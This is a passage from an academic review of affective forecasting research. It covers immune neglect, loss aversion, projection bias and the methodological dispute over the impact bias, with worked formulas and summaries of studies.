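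Forecasters expected that the option to swap prints would not affect how much they liked the one they kept. But students whose choice was final came to favour their print more strongly than students who could swap. The pattern was much the same after the chance to swap had expired, although by then only marginally significant (p = .06). Only one student had asked to swap. Both groups reported thinking about the prints about equally often, so the amount of attention they gave them probably does not explain the difference.

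Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment to rule out the possibility that students with a final choice had chosen more carefully because they knew the rule in advance. Students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. They learned whether they could exchange the poster only after choosing it. Fifteen minutes later, students with a final choice ranked their poster 0.71 places higher than before on average, while students who could exchange theirs ranked it 0.07 places lower. Forecasters again expected no benefit from a final choice. When Gilbert and Ebert described the experiment to 89 other students, 66.3 per cent said they would prefer to be able to exchange the poster.

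That preference may still be reasonable, because a gain of less than one place in nine is little to give up for protection against a bad choice. Gilbert and Ebert accept that this protection can be worth having when people must choose a job or a home without knowing much about it. The woman might sensibly ask her present employer to keep her post open for a year, but she should consider that she may settle less happily into the new job if she can go back.

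### Why a small harm can last longer

If only a serious hurt sets off the defences, it may fade faster than a slight one. Suppose the hurt remaining after t days is

F(t) = F₀ × rᵗ

where F₀ is the hurt at the start and r is the share that remains from one day to the next. In an invented example, a friend's betrayal starts at 8 and sets off the defences, so only half the hurt remains each day. A stranger's rude remark starts at 4 and does not set them off, so 90 per cent remains. After two days the betrayal is down to 8 × 0.5² = 2, but the remark is still at 4 × 0.9² = 3.24.

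Gilbert, Lieberman and colleagues (2004) found in *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad* that participants expected to dislike someone who hurt them a lot for longer than someone who hurt them a little, but the opposite happened. Dislike differs from unhappiness, though. Someone may forgive a friend because the friendship is worth keeping and still feel sad about what happened.

### Losing money

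Most people refuse an even chance of winning or losing money unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. Psychologists call this reluctance loss aversion. A simple formula for the value of such a bet is

V = ½G − ½λL

where G is the possible gain, L is the possible loss and λ is how much more heavily a person weighs losses than gains. Take a bet that could win $5 or lose $3. With λ = 2, its value is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the person refuses. With λ = 1, it is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, so the person accepts. If losing really feels twice as bad as winning feels good, people who want to feel good are right to refuse.

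In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) tested whether losing money affects people as much as they expect. They gave 51 students $5 each, then tossed a coin to decide whether they won $5 or lost $3. In a pretest, 16 of 21 people had been unwilling to take this bet. The students expected losing $3 to affect their mood more than winning $5. But those who lost were happier than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while the winners' predictions were about right.

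Some of the students also predicted what they would be thinking about after ten minutes, and later listed what they had thought about. Among those who went on to lose, about 63 per cent had expected to think about their disappointment, but only 29 per cent did. About 42 per cent had expected to think about the $2 they would still have gained overall, and 75 per cent did. This is nearly direct evidence of the defences, because it compares the thoughts people expected with the thoughts they had. But it comes from only 12 losers, and unlike a gambler who loses her own savings, they could console themselves with a profit, because the researchers had given them $5 first.

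Kermer and colleagues accept that losses may sometimes affect people more than gains do, but argue that people would still overestimate the difference. Their experiments used stakes of a few dollars, so they cannot show whether this is true of large losses. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) conclude from these experiments and later research that people's loss aversion when they choose is unrelated to how happy they are after gains and losses. This suggests that greater pain from losses is not why some people avoid them more strongly, but it does not establish that mistaken forecasts cause the avoidance. Researchers could test this directly by correcting people's forecasts and checking whether they then accept more bets.

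### Understanding dulls pleasure too

Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *Explaining Away*, propose a broader account that covers good events as well as bad ones. In their account, people attend to events that matter to them and that they don't yet understand, react strongly, find an explanation and then adapt. Once an event makes sense, they think about it less often and feel less when they do. A professor who gets tenure may soon see it as the natural result of her work, and the thrill fades. The psychological immune system is, on this view, a special case in which people also want the explanation to comfort them.

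If explaining a good event makes its pleasure fade, making the event harder to explain should prolong the pleasure. Wilson, Gilbert and two colleagues tested this with *Rudy*, an uplifting film about a man who achieves his dream of playing football for Notre Dame. Viewers then read two equally happy accounts of his later life, and some learned which was true. Five minutes later, viewers who had not learned this were in a better mood than those who had, and they reported having thought more about the accounts.

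The same team also gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Wilson and Gilbert report that students were happier five minutes later if the card's text made it hard to tell why they had received the money. Forecasters expected the opposite, so people seem to overlook that understanding an event dulls pleasure as well as pain. But these effects lasted minutes, while the professors had years to get used to tenure. Nobody measured how the professors explained their success, so focalism remains an equally good explanation of their error.

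On this account, even an unwelcome explanation of a bad event can be better than none. Wilson and Gilbert cite a study of people who took a genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. A year later, people with bad results were as happy as people with good results, and those with inconclusive results were the least happy. Wilson and Gilbert also note that bereaved people who find meaning in a death recover faster. Finding meaning may speed recovery, or people who are already recovering may find it easier to see meaning in what happened.

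The personality study shows that the type of explanation also matters. Two clinicians who agree provide a clearer explanation than a computer program, but their verdict left confident students less happy than the program's did. Wilson and Gilbert allow for this by saying that people adapt slowly to an explanation that forces them to change how they see themselves.

### What would count against the theory

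Immune neglect would be shown to be wrong if forecasters regularly allowed for how easily they would explain an event away, or if having an excuse did not help people recover. In practice, a defender could explain many results that seem to contradict it. If an excuse does not help, the event may not have hurt enough to set off the defences. If a severe harm outlasts a mild one, both or neither may have set them off. If people overestimate their joy, one of the other five causes may be responsible.

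Gilbert and colleagues guarded against the first of these escapes in the personality study. They predicted that students with a low opinion of themselves would feel the same whoever had classified them, because the mundane label would not upset them, and they did. They also had separate evidence for this assumption, since forecasters with a low opinion of themselves were more likely to expect that label. The research on mild and severe harms needs a similar safeguard, a way to tell beforehand which harms are serious enough to set off the defences. Without one, the theory can explain faster recovery from either kind. A stricter test would measure distress immediately after the event, record the excuses people make, and check whether those who make more excuses underestimate their recovery by more.

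The explanation-based account has a similar gap. People who study wine often come to enjoy a good bottle more, although they understand it better. Wilson and Gilbert reply that the taster now notices flavours she had missed, so she starts reacting and explaining again. Unless the theory specifies in advance when understanding restarts this process and when it ends it, both a rise and a fall in pleasure would be consistent with the theory.

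## Projecting present feelings and tastes onto the future

People who shop just before dinner tend to buy too much food. They know they will not be this hungry all week, but their hunger still affects what they predict they will want. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) suggest that people predict their wants by starting from what they want now and adjusting for any changes. This works while tastes are stable. When hunger, fear or tiredness alters them, people usually adjust in the right direction but not far enough. This error is called projection bias. It does not depend on any event, and it can make a forecast too low or too high.

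### A formula for the bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express the idea as a weighted average:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, in a broad sense that includes owning an object or living with an illness. Her state when she consumes it is s, and her present state is s′. The utility she will get from it is u(c, s), the utility she would get from it in her present state is u(c, s′), and the utility she predicts is ũ(c, s | s′). The strength of the bias, α, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 she predicts correctly, and at 1 she expects her future tastes to match her present ones.

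Suppose a hungry woman is thinking of buying a lasagne for Sunday evening, when she will be full after a family lunch. Eating it would give her 10 units of enjoyment if she were hungry and will give her 2 when she is full. If α is 0.25, she predicts

(0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 10) = 4

If the price is worth 3 units to her, she buys a meal that she will enjoy less than whatever else she could have bought. Now suppose she shops when full for an evening when she will be hungry. She predicts

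(0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 2) = 8

At a price worth 9 units she doesn't buy the lasagne, although it would have given her 10. In both cases she knows how hungry she will be but misjudges how much her hunger will change her enjoyment.

Loewenstein and colleagues admit that a single α is too simple. It implies, for example, that someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine can predict the effects of thirst and of addiction equally well.

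### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen tested the effect of hunger on the snack choices of 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. They promised each person a free snack in a week and asked which one they would want. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and a nut snack. Some employees chose just after lunch, when they were probably full, and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. The researchers also told each person whether the snack would arrive just after lunch or late in the afternoon, which made four groups of 50. The table shows the percentage in each group who chose an unhealthy snack.

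| State when choosing | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Full | 56 | 26 |

People allowed for their future hunger, since both rows show fewer unhealthy choices for the time after lunch. But their present hunger also raised unhealthy choices, by 22 percentage points when they would be hungry at delivery and by 16 points when they would be full. Loewenstein and colleagues treat the groups whose state would not change, at 78 and 26 per cent, as showing people's true tastes. The other two groups fall between these figures, as the formula predicts. If the percentages are a rough measure of utility, α is 16/52, or about 0.3, for people who chose while hungry and 22/52, or about 0.4, for people who chose while full.

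The result is harder to interpret because of what happened a week later, when the researchers let everyone choose again. Between 62 and 82 per cent of those who had chosen fruit, depending on the group, now took an unhealthy snack, and hardly anyone switched the other way. People switched even if they were in the same state both times, so projection cannot be the main reason for the switch. Read and van Leeuwen attribute it to the pull of immediate pleasure, which leads people to plan self-control for next week that they will not exercise today.

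Among people who chose while hungry for a time when they would be full, 42 per cent picked an unhealthy snack, but about 82 per cent took one when the time came. They had therefore chosen too few unhealthy snacks in advance, judged by what they later wanted, and hunger had brought their choices closer to it. The experiment is good evidence that present hunger influences choices for later, but weaker evidence that it makes those choices less satisfying, because the researchers did not ask how much people enjoyed what they ate.

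### Calm and aroused states

People have difficulty imagining themselves in a different state. Loewenstein calls this an intrapersonal empathy gap because it resembles the difficulty of understanding someone else's feelings. In a cold-to-hot gap, a calm person underestimates the force of hunger, pain, fear or desire. In a hot-to-cold gap, an aroused person fails to appreciate what they will want after calming down. For hunger, Read and van Leeuwen found no sign that either gap was larger.

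In an experiment on curiosity, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had already tried it, which suggests that the first group did not foresee how much they would want the answers. Pain also seems hard to imagine. In another study, people who had not yet put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt.

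Craving can influence even choices about a familiar routine. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study of heroin addicts who came to a clinic for buprenorphine, a drug similar to methadone. The patients chose between an extra dose and extra cash, to receive at a visit five days later. Those who chose just before that day's dose valued the extra one almost twice as highly as those who chose just after it. Both groups were choosing for the same visit, so their present craving should have made no difference. The first group may have valued the dose too highly or the second too little, and we cannot tell which from this comparison.

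People can also underestimate how strong a craving will become. Among American high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, only 15 per cent predicted that they might be smoking in five years, but 42 per cent were still smoking then. Heavy smokers made a smaller error. Of these, 68 per cent predicted that they would still smoke, and 80 per cent still smoked at least half a pack a day. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that the students may also have been too optimistic about their self-control.

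An empathy gap occurs when people fail to foresee a desire, so a change of mind alone does not prove one. In Homer's story, Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. He predicted his desire correctly, so he showed no empathy gap. Healthy people may not foresee what they will want when they are ill, which is one reason to question the decisions they make in advance about medical treatment.

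### Coats and cars

Projection bias can cost more when people buy things that last. Suppose a coat will last D days, is worth m̄ on an average day and is worth m today. Leaving aside the price, a buyer with projection bias values it at

D × [m̄ + α(m − m̄)]

If the coat will last 100 days and wearing it is worth $2 on an average day, it is worth $200 in total. On a freezing day, when wearing it is worth $6, a buyer with an α of 0.25 values the coat at 100 × (2 + 0.25 × 4) = $300. On a mild day, when wearing it is worth nothing, she values it at 100 × (2 − 0.25 × 2) = $150. At a price of $250, she buys it on the freezing day and loses $50. At $180, she wrongly refuses it on the mild day.

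When shoppers have only one chance to buy a coat, projection bias is as likely to make them wrongly refuse it as wrongly buy it. Wrongly buying becomes more likely when they have many chances, because someone who refuses the coat on Monday can still buy it on Friday, while someone who has bought it may be unable to return it. Projection bias should therefore lead people to buy too many durable goods, which gives sellers a reason to reach them when they are in the mood to buy.

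Where returns are easy, these mistakes should lead people to return more goods. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) tested this with about two million orders of cold-weather clothing. They estimated that items ordered on a day 30°F colder were 3.95 per cent more likely to be returned. If 20 per cent of coats normally came back, that would become about 20.8 per cent. The effect is small but in the direction that projection bias predicts. If buyers predicted accurately, a cold day should make no difference to returns, or should even reduce them, because more cold days are likely to follow and the coat will be useful at once.

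Other explanations are possible. Cold weather may attract hesitant customers who return more of what they buy, or buyers may correctly predict their tastes but expect too cold a winter. Assuming projection explains the pattern, Conlin and colleagues estimated α at about 0.5, which would put buyers' predictions roughly halfway between their present and future tastes.

In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases*, Busse, Pope and colleagues (2015) used data on more than 40 million vehicle sales and found that the weather at the time of purchase influenced whether people bought a convertible or a four-wheel-drive vehicle. People usually keep a car through several winters and summers, so one sunny or snowy day should hardly matter.

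The car study supports projection bias less directly than the clothing study. Sunshine may draw attention to a folding roof, as focalism would predict, or it may make a test drive more informative. Some buyers may care a lot about driving with the roof down that afternoon. We can't tell from the choice of car alone whether buyers later regretted it, whereas someone who returns a coat has changed their mind.

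### Tastes and values that change slowly

Owning something can also change how much a person wants it. People usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Behavioral Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Bushong, 2025), describes an experiment by Loewenstein and Adler in which students saw a mug and predicted the lowest price they would accept for it if it were theirs. Undergraduates predicted $3.73 on average but asked for $5.40 once they had the mug. Business students predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Both groups underestimated how attached they would become to the mug. The true error may be larger, because students who had made no prediction asked for more ($6.46 for undergraduates and $4.98 for business students). Making a prediction may therefore have lowered students' later asking prices.

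People's values and preferences change over the years, and people may underestimate how much they will change, too. In a 2013 study, Jordi Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked people how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years or would change over the next ten. People reported more change in the past than they expected in the future. The researchers called this the "end of history illusion", because people seemed to think they had finished changing.

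The main criticism is that the evidence on values and tastes comes from comparing predictions with memories. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions could still be accurate. For example, Read and van Leeuwen cite research suggesting that people who expect to grow more conservative with age remember having been more liberal than they were. But they also cite evidence that people base their memories of old attitudes largely on their present ones, which would hide past change and make the illusion look smaller than it is.

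Predicting no change can also be sensible when the direction of change is unknown. Suppose a man rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 7 and is equally likely to rate it 4 or 6 in ten years. His best single forecast is the average, 5, even though his rating is certain to move by one point. A researcher who compares the size of predicted and actual changes, ignoring their direction, would wrongly conclude that he thinks he will stay the same. A better study would ask him how far he expects his rating to move in either direction, then ask for his rating again ten years later.

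### Where projection bias and the impact bias differ

The impact bias makes people overestimate the effect of an event, while projection bias pulls their forecasts towards their present state, so the two can push in opposite directions. A comfortable person about to put a hand in ice water should overestimate the pain according to the impact bias, but underestimate it according to projection bias. In the study that Read and van Leeuwen describe, people underestimated it. Researchers can also test for projection bias differently, by varying people's present state while keeping the future one the same, as in the snack experiment.

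The two biases overlap when people fail to foresee hedonic adaptation, the fading of an emotional reaction while its cause continues. Suppose the woman with the job offer is used to spending $30,000 a year and will spend $40,000 in the new job. In a simple version of the model, she gets one unit of pleasure for every $1,000 she spends above what she is used to. She gets 10 units at first, but none once she is used to spending $40,000. If α is 0.5, she expects to keep (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 10) = 5 units.

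Loewenstein and colleagues classify this as projection bias, but it is also an example of the durability bias. As with the home buyers, we couldn't tell from an overestimate alone whether projection bias or focalism caused it. The model also predicts that, under plausible assumptions, she will spend more and save less than she planned as her tastes change.

Some findings do not fit the formula. Because α lies between 0 and 1, a predicted change in taste can never be too large or in the wrong direction. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception, since people expect to get used to it but often become more irritated. Read and van Leeuwen cite Kahneman and Jackie Snell's finding that people greatly overestimated how tired they would become of the same food or music. The people who chose too much variety in their Monday snacks may have made the same mistake. It seems that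 people expect too little change when the future state is hard to imagine, as with hunger or pain, but can expect too much when they have a mistaken theory about how their tastes will change.

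## How large the errors are, and how much comes from the way questions are asked

Most evidence for the impact bias comes from studies that ask people to imagine an event and predict their general happiness some time after it, then later ask them to report their general happiness without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspect that people take the first question to be about their feelings toward the event. If so, they will seem to have exaggerated even if they predicted those feelings exactly.

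### An election and an exam

Levine and colleagues tested this on 394 students who favoured Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the vote, half of them predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his victory. On a scale from 1 to 9, Obama's supporters predicted 7.43 on the general question and 7.50 on the specific one, while McCain's supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. The students seem to have treated the two questions as the same.

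A few days after the election, the wording of the question strongly affected students' answers. The researchers again assigned the questions at random. Students who rated their general happiness showed the usual impact bias. Obama's supporters were less happy than they had forecast, and McCain's were much less unhappy. Among students who rated their happiness about Obama's victory, Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had forecast, and McCain's were as unhappy as they had forecast.

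Forecasts correlated with later feelings at 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. The higher figure exaggerates how well individual students knew themselves, because it pools supporters of the two candidates. Anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have made a good forecast. If the students' later feelings were as spread out as their forecasts, the difference between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of about 0.55.

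The specific question may measure opinions as well as feelings. Levine and colleagues told students to report the emotion they felt at that moment. But a committed McCain supporter would be unlikely to say that Obama's victory made him happy, even if he rarely thought about it. His forecast would then be accurate partly because his politics had not changed.

The researchers asked 99 students the general question and then asked what they thought it had meant. About 75 per cent said they took it to mean how they would feel specifically when the election result came to mind, not for most of the day. When the two meanings were described differently, 81 per cent chose the specific one. When students were grouped by their answers to the first descriptions, those who had misread the question predicted a happiness of 7.74, and those who had read it correctly predicted 7.04.

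If misreading the question inflates forecasts, clarifying it should moderate them. In another study, 181 students predicted how happy they would feel in general in the week after getting an exam grade. About half of them first predicted how happy they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. These students then had reason to think that the general question was about something other than their feelings about the grade. The table shows both groups' forecasts for the grade they later received, and their general happiness two to seven days after receiving it.

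| Grade | Usual question: forecast | Usual question: reported | Clarified question: forecast | Clarified question: reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 4.42 | 6.36 | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| As expected | 7.81 | 6.45 | 6.00 | 6.40 |
| Higher than expected | 8.27 | 6.55 | 6.78 | 5.44 |

Most students did worse than they had expected, and for them the two extra questions reduced the average error by about two thirds, from 1.94 points to 0.63. Levine and colleagues also conclude that clarification removed the error for students who did better than expected, but only nine of these students had answered the clarified question. Those nine still overestimated by 1.34 points, compared with 1.72 for the usual question, and the difference between their forecasts and reports was not significant because the group was so small.

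A further study with 163 students suggests that the extra questions helped only partly by reducing misreading. The questions cut the share of students who misread the general question from 63 to 39 per cent by one measure and from 57 to 32 per cent by another. They also raised the average forecast for a disappointing grade from 3.48 to 4.94, but Levine and colleagues estimated that the change in reading accounted for only 0.14 points of that rise. The true share may be larger, since a forced choice between two descriptions is a crude measure of what someone understood. Even so, most of the improvement remains unexplained. One possible reason is that some students avoided giving the same answer twice.

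### Why misreading is not focalism

Misreading and focalism can both produce a forecast that looks too extreme, but only focalism is a mistake about the future. Suppose that a person's average happiness is

H = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the share of the time she spends thinking about an event, a is her happiness while she thinks about it, and b is her happiness the rest of the time. In an invented example, a woman's happiness is 9 when she thinks about her new job and 6 when she doesn't, and she thinks about it a tenth of the time. Her average happiness is (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × 6) = 6.3.

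If she expects to think about the job 60 per cent of the time, she forecasts (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 6) = 7.8. This is focalism, and it could lead her to give up too much for the job. If she instead takes the question to be about how she will feel when she thinks about the job, she answers 9. A researcher would record an even larger error, although she correctly answered the question as she understood it, and her answer does not show what she expects her average happiness to be.

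Wilson and colleagues anticipated this objection in their football paper and replied that people may read the question this way because they expect to think about the event so much, which is what focalism means. If so, correcting the reading should require reminding people of other activities. But the two extra questions in the exam study mentioned only the grade. In a later analysis, Levine and colleagues found that students who answered them expected to think about their grade just as often as the other students did.

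Levine and Kaplan also repeated, with 290 people, the earlier study in which students imagined a fatal accident in space. Those who first filled in a diary of a typical day again made more moderate forecasts, at 4.34 against 3.96 on a scale where 5 meant average happiness. Expecting to think about the accident and misreading the question were each associated with gloomier forecasts, even with the other held constant, which suggests that both contribute to the apparent bias.

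The diary also reduced misreading, from 44 to 32 per cent. Some of its effect in the football and space studies may therefore have come from making the question clearer rather than from correcting how people imagined the future. That would weaken those studies as evidence for focalism, although football fans who kept the diary did expect to think about the game less.

### Pooling the published studies

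Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants, from research published up to the end of 2010. They measured the error in each study with Hedges's g, which is roughly

g = (average forecast − average report) / standard deviation

with the sign set so that a positive value means people expected a stronger reaction than they had. The overall average was 0.55. If ratings on a 9-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, that is an overestimate of 1.1 points.

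The average combines types of study with very different results. Levine and colleagues grouped the results by whether the question about people's actual feelings mentioned the event, and by whether people answered it immediately after the event or later.

| Question about actual feelings | Average error (g) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General, after a delay | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
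| Specific, after a delay | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| General, immediately | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| Specific, immediately | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Only the usual procedure, a general question after a delay, produced an average error significantly different from zero. Levine and colleagues take this as evidence that people predict their feelings about an event fairly well. But only seven studies used a specific question after a delay, and the confidence interval for their average error extends from no bias to almost the average for the usual procedure, so these studies are compatible with either no bias or a large one.

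The studies differed in more than their questions. Researchers who ask about a specific event may choose different events than researchers who ask about general happiness. In the election study, everyone considered the same event and was randomly assigned a question, so it is stronger evidence that wording matters.

### The dispute with Wilson and Gilbert

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, wrote that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, used a faulty classification, combined conditions meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) responded to each criticism in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*.

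On the missing studies, they replied that they had set rules for their search and applied them throughout, while Wilson and Gilbert had picked particular studies without stating any rules. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not settle whether including the missing studies would have changed the averages.

The dispute over classification was mainly about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had counted even a two-minute pause or a few unrelated questions. Wilson and Gilbert objected that people are obviously still thinking about the event after two minutes. To test this, Levine and colleagues ran a version of the 1998 study in which people read a newspaper story about a child's death. On a 9-point scale of how bad they would feel, people who read only a summary predicted 4.92 for the full story. Those who read the full story reported 4.33 if they answered at once,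 3.41 if they first answered questions about how well written it was, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

Short interruptions clearly matter, which supports the classification. The evidence that people accurately predicted their immediate reaction is weaker. Their forecasts were still 0.59 points too high. This difference was not significant after a correction for comparing several groups (p = .16), but it would have been without the correction (p of about .04).

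The remaining criticisms affect the averages directly. Some studies include a condition designed to reduce overestimation, such as a reminder of other events, and including it in the average makes the ordinary bias look smaller. When Wilson and Gilbert removed these conditions, the error for specific questions after a delay rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and became statistically significant. Levine and colleagues replied that significance is unstable with only seven studies. That is true, but it also limits what they can conclude from their own nonsignificant results.

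Wilson and Gilbert also recoded several studies that asked a specific question immediately, which changed the average from −0.01 to 0.50. In one of these studies, students had overestimated both the good and the bad feelings they would have about a spring break holiday. Levine and colleagues treated the holiday as a good event, so the two errors cancelled out, whereas Wilson and Gilbert counted both as overestimates. Levine and colleagues objected that nobody had applied this rule to the other mixed events in the analysis, and that doing so would reverse the bias in some of Wilson and Gilbert's best-known studies.

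Wilson and Gilbert calculate that people overestimate their feelings about an event by about half a standard deviation, while Levine and colleagues put the error between zero and 0.37 standard deviations. Even with Wilson and Gilbert's coding, however, the general question after a delay produced significantly larger errors than the specific question asked immediately (p = .03). The usual procedure therefore appears to give a higher estimate than the alternatives on both sets of figures.

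The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that people often fail to foresee how quickly they will adapt, and overestimate both how much they will think about events and how much events will affect their overall mood. In 1998, Gilbert and colleagues suggested that people may be fairly good at predicting how strong a feeling will be at its peak, immediately after an event. But in 2013, Wilson and Gilbert rejected the claim that people predict the initial intensity of their feelings better than earlier research had indicated.

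Levine and colleagues also argue that predicting these feelings accurately is useful even if they are rare. Parents who have lost a child may eventually feel much as they did before on most days, but they are still right to fear losing another. Someone choosing a concert or putting off a visit to the dentist mainly needs to know how the experience will feel. For a job or a house, how people will feel in general matters more, because they live with the choice for years and spend most of that time thinking about other things.

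### Predicting strength, frequency and mood separately

Some of the same researchers compared these types of forecast in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019), and posted their hypotheses before collecting the data. They asked 643 students in California and Texas about an exam two weeks before it and again two days after they learned their grade. The table shows how far the students overestimated their feelings on 9-point scales.

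| What students predicted | Average overestimate |
|---|---|
| How they would feel in general | 2.02 |
| How often they would feel happy or unhappy about the grade | 1.16 |
| How much the grade would affect their overall mood | 0.55 |
| How strongly they would feel about the grade | 0.36 |

As Lench and colleagues had predicted, students were most accurate about the strength of their feelings. But they still overestimated it significantly, whereas the 2012 exam study had found no error. They were only slightly less accurate about the effect on their mood, and the difference in accuracy was barely significant (p = .049).

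The gap between the general question and the mood question is harder to interpret. Both concern overall mood, yet the error was nearly four times as large for the general question. Misreading could explain this. But to answer the mood question, people must also judge how much of their mood the grade has caused, and they may be no better at that after the exam than before it. Someone who wrongly believes that grades affect her mood could give the same wrong answer before and after, which would make her forecast appear accurate.

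Students who most overestimated how often they would think about their grade also tended to overestimate how often they would feel happy or unhappy about it and how much it would affect their mood. The link with errors about how strongly they would feel was weaker. This pattern fits focalism. Lench and colleagues found a similar pattern of accuracy among 706 Americans after the 2016 presidential election. Overestimates of the election's effect on mood grew as time passed.

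People can also predict their feelings about an event over much longer periods, at least if it has already happened. In *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* (2016), Doré, Meksin and colleagues surveyed Americans days after the attacks and again in 2002, 2004 and 2011. In each of the first three surveys, people rated their sadness, fear and anger about the attacks from 1 to 5 and predicted what their ratings would be around the time of the next survey.

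Between 2001 and 2002 these feelings weakened by 0.49 points on average. Forecasts were 0.13 points too low, so people had expected slightly too much fading, which is the opposite of the durability bias. From 2004 to 2011 the feelings weakened by another 0.32 points, and forecasts were 0.16 points too high, so people had foreseen about half the change. They also foresaw that different emotions would fade at different rates. In 2001 they felt about as much fear as anger, but they expected anger to be 0.50 points stronger than fear a year later, and the actual gap was 0.52.

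Only 202 of the 2,117 people who completed the first survey finished all four. They resembled those who dropped out in age, sex and politics, but people who keep answering long, unpaid surveys about an attack for ten years may have unusually steady feelings about it. Participants also already knew how the attack made them feel, unlike someone imagining a first divorce. In Doré and colleagues' analysis, people's current feelings accounted for a little under half of the link between forecasts and later feelings, and their memories of 2001 accounted for about a tenth.

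That link was also stronger than usual, at 0.57 on a scale comparable to a correlation. In Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis of 16 earlier studies, the average correlation was 0.28. According to the Association for Psychological Science, all of these studies compared forecasts and reports from the same people about the same event. We can work out what such a correlation would mean for the HIV clinic in Gosling's example. If forecasts and feelings both follow a normal distribution, the proportion of the more worried half of clients who will turn out to be in the more distressed half is

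½ + arcsin(r) / π

This is 59 per cent for r = 0.28 and 69 per cent for r = 0.57, against 50 per cent for a random choice. People's forecasts therefore help somewhat to predict who will feel worse than others, but in most of these studies not very much.

### When people expect too little

Some experiences turn out better than people expect. Moeck and colleagues note that *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude* (Epley and Schroeder, 2014) found that people underestimate how good they will feel when interacting with strangers. Someone who expects talking to a fellow passenger to be a chore may sit in silence and miss a pleasant journey.

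Lench and colleagues describe a similar finding by Dunn and colleagues. They explain that people try to make a good impression on a stranger, which improves the conversation, but do not consider this when forecasting. More generally, people may underestimate a feeling when something that will strengthen it is not obvious in advance. The smell of baking biscuits, for example, can make an experience more enjoyable than a description suggests.

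People can also underestimate how bad an experience will feel. Moeck and colleagues cite research showing this for social exclusion, and Levine and colleagues mention that widows and widowers underestimate the grief they will feel around the anniversary of their partner's death. In both cases, it would be wrong to advise people to expect less distress than they fear.

Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017) offer a theory of when people overestimate their reaction to an event and when they underestimate it. As Moeck and colleagues summarise it, people are most likely to overestimate their reaction if they expect the event to have a large impact, think it probable and feel close to it. Smaller, less likely or more distant events should therefore produce less overestimation, or even underestimation. Lench and colleagues describe a related idea from the same article, that forecasters attend to the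 basic features that usually determine how good or bad an event is, while people living through it respond to all its detail.

A man who could win either $5 or $5,000 in a raffle may think almost entirely about the size of the prize when he forecasts his feelings, so he expects to feel very little about $5. If he wins it, he also hears his name called and sees his friends cheer, and he is more pleased than he expected. The theory can explain why people overestimate their feelings in studies of break-ups and elections but sometimes do not in studies of minor encounters. It also suggests that researchers have found the impact bias so often partly because they have studied the kinds of event most likely to produce it.

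### Ordinary days and weeks

Most forecasts people make are about ordinary days. Moeck and colleagues compared 209 Australians' forecasts of their feelings for the next day and the next week with what they felt. The table shows the average error on a 100-point scale, where a plus sign means people forecast more feeling than they had.

| Forecast | Compared with ratings in the moment | Compared with a summary afterwards |
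|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings, next day | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Positive feelings, next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Negative feelings, next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

When people predicted their feelings for the next day, their errors were small or absent. They slightly overestimated their positive feelings, mainly because they expected to be more excited and enthusiastic than they were. They made little or no error about how relaxed and peaceful they would feel.

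In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people expected about two thirds more negative feeling over the week than they had, predicting an average of 39.7 and experiencing 23.7. The error was 0.89 standard deviations, as large as the average that Levine and colleagues found for general questions after a delay. This doesn't fit Moeck and colleagues' conclusion that people's errors were small when they occurred. Nobody asked people to imagine an event when they made these forecasts, so misreading a question about an event cannot explain the error.

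People's forecasts of negative feelings for single days averaged only 29.5, so something about the weekly forecast may have raised it. They made it once, in a long questionnaire before the daily ratings began. They may have pictured the worst parts of the week, or used the scale differently before they had practised with it. The weekly forecast covered only sadness and anxiety, while the later ratings included dullness and irritation, but the result was the same when Moeck and colleagues compared only the matching items. People missed nearly 30 per cent of the surveys during the day. If they missed more of them when they were upset, the ratings would understate how bad the week was.

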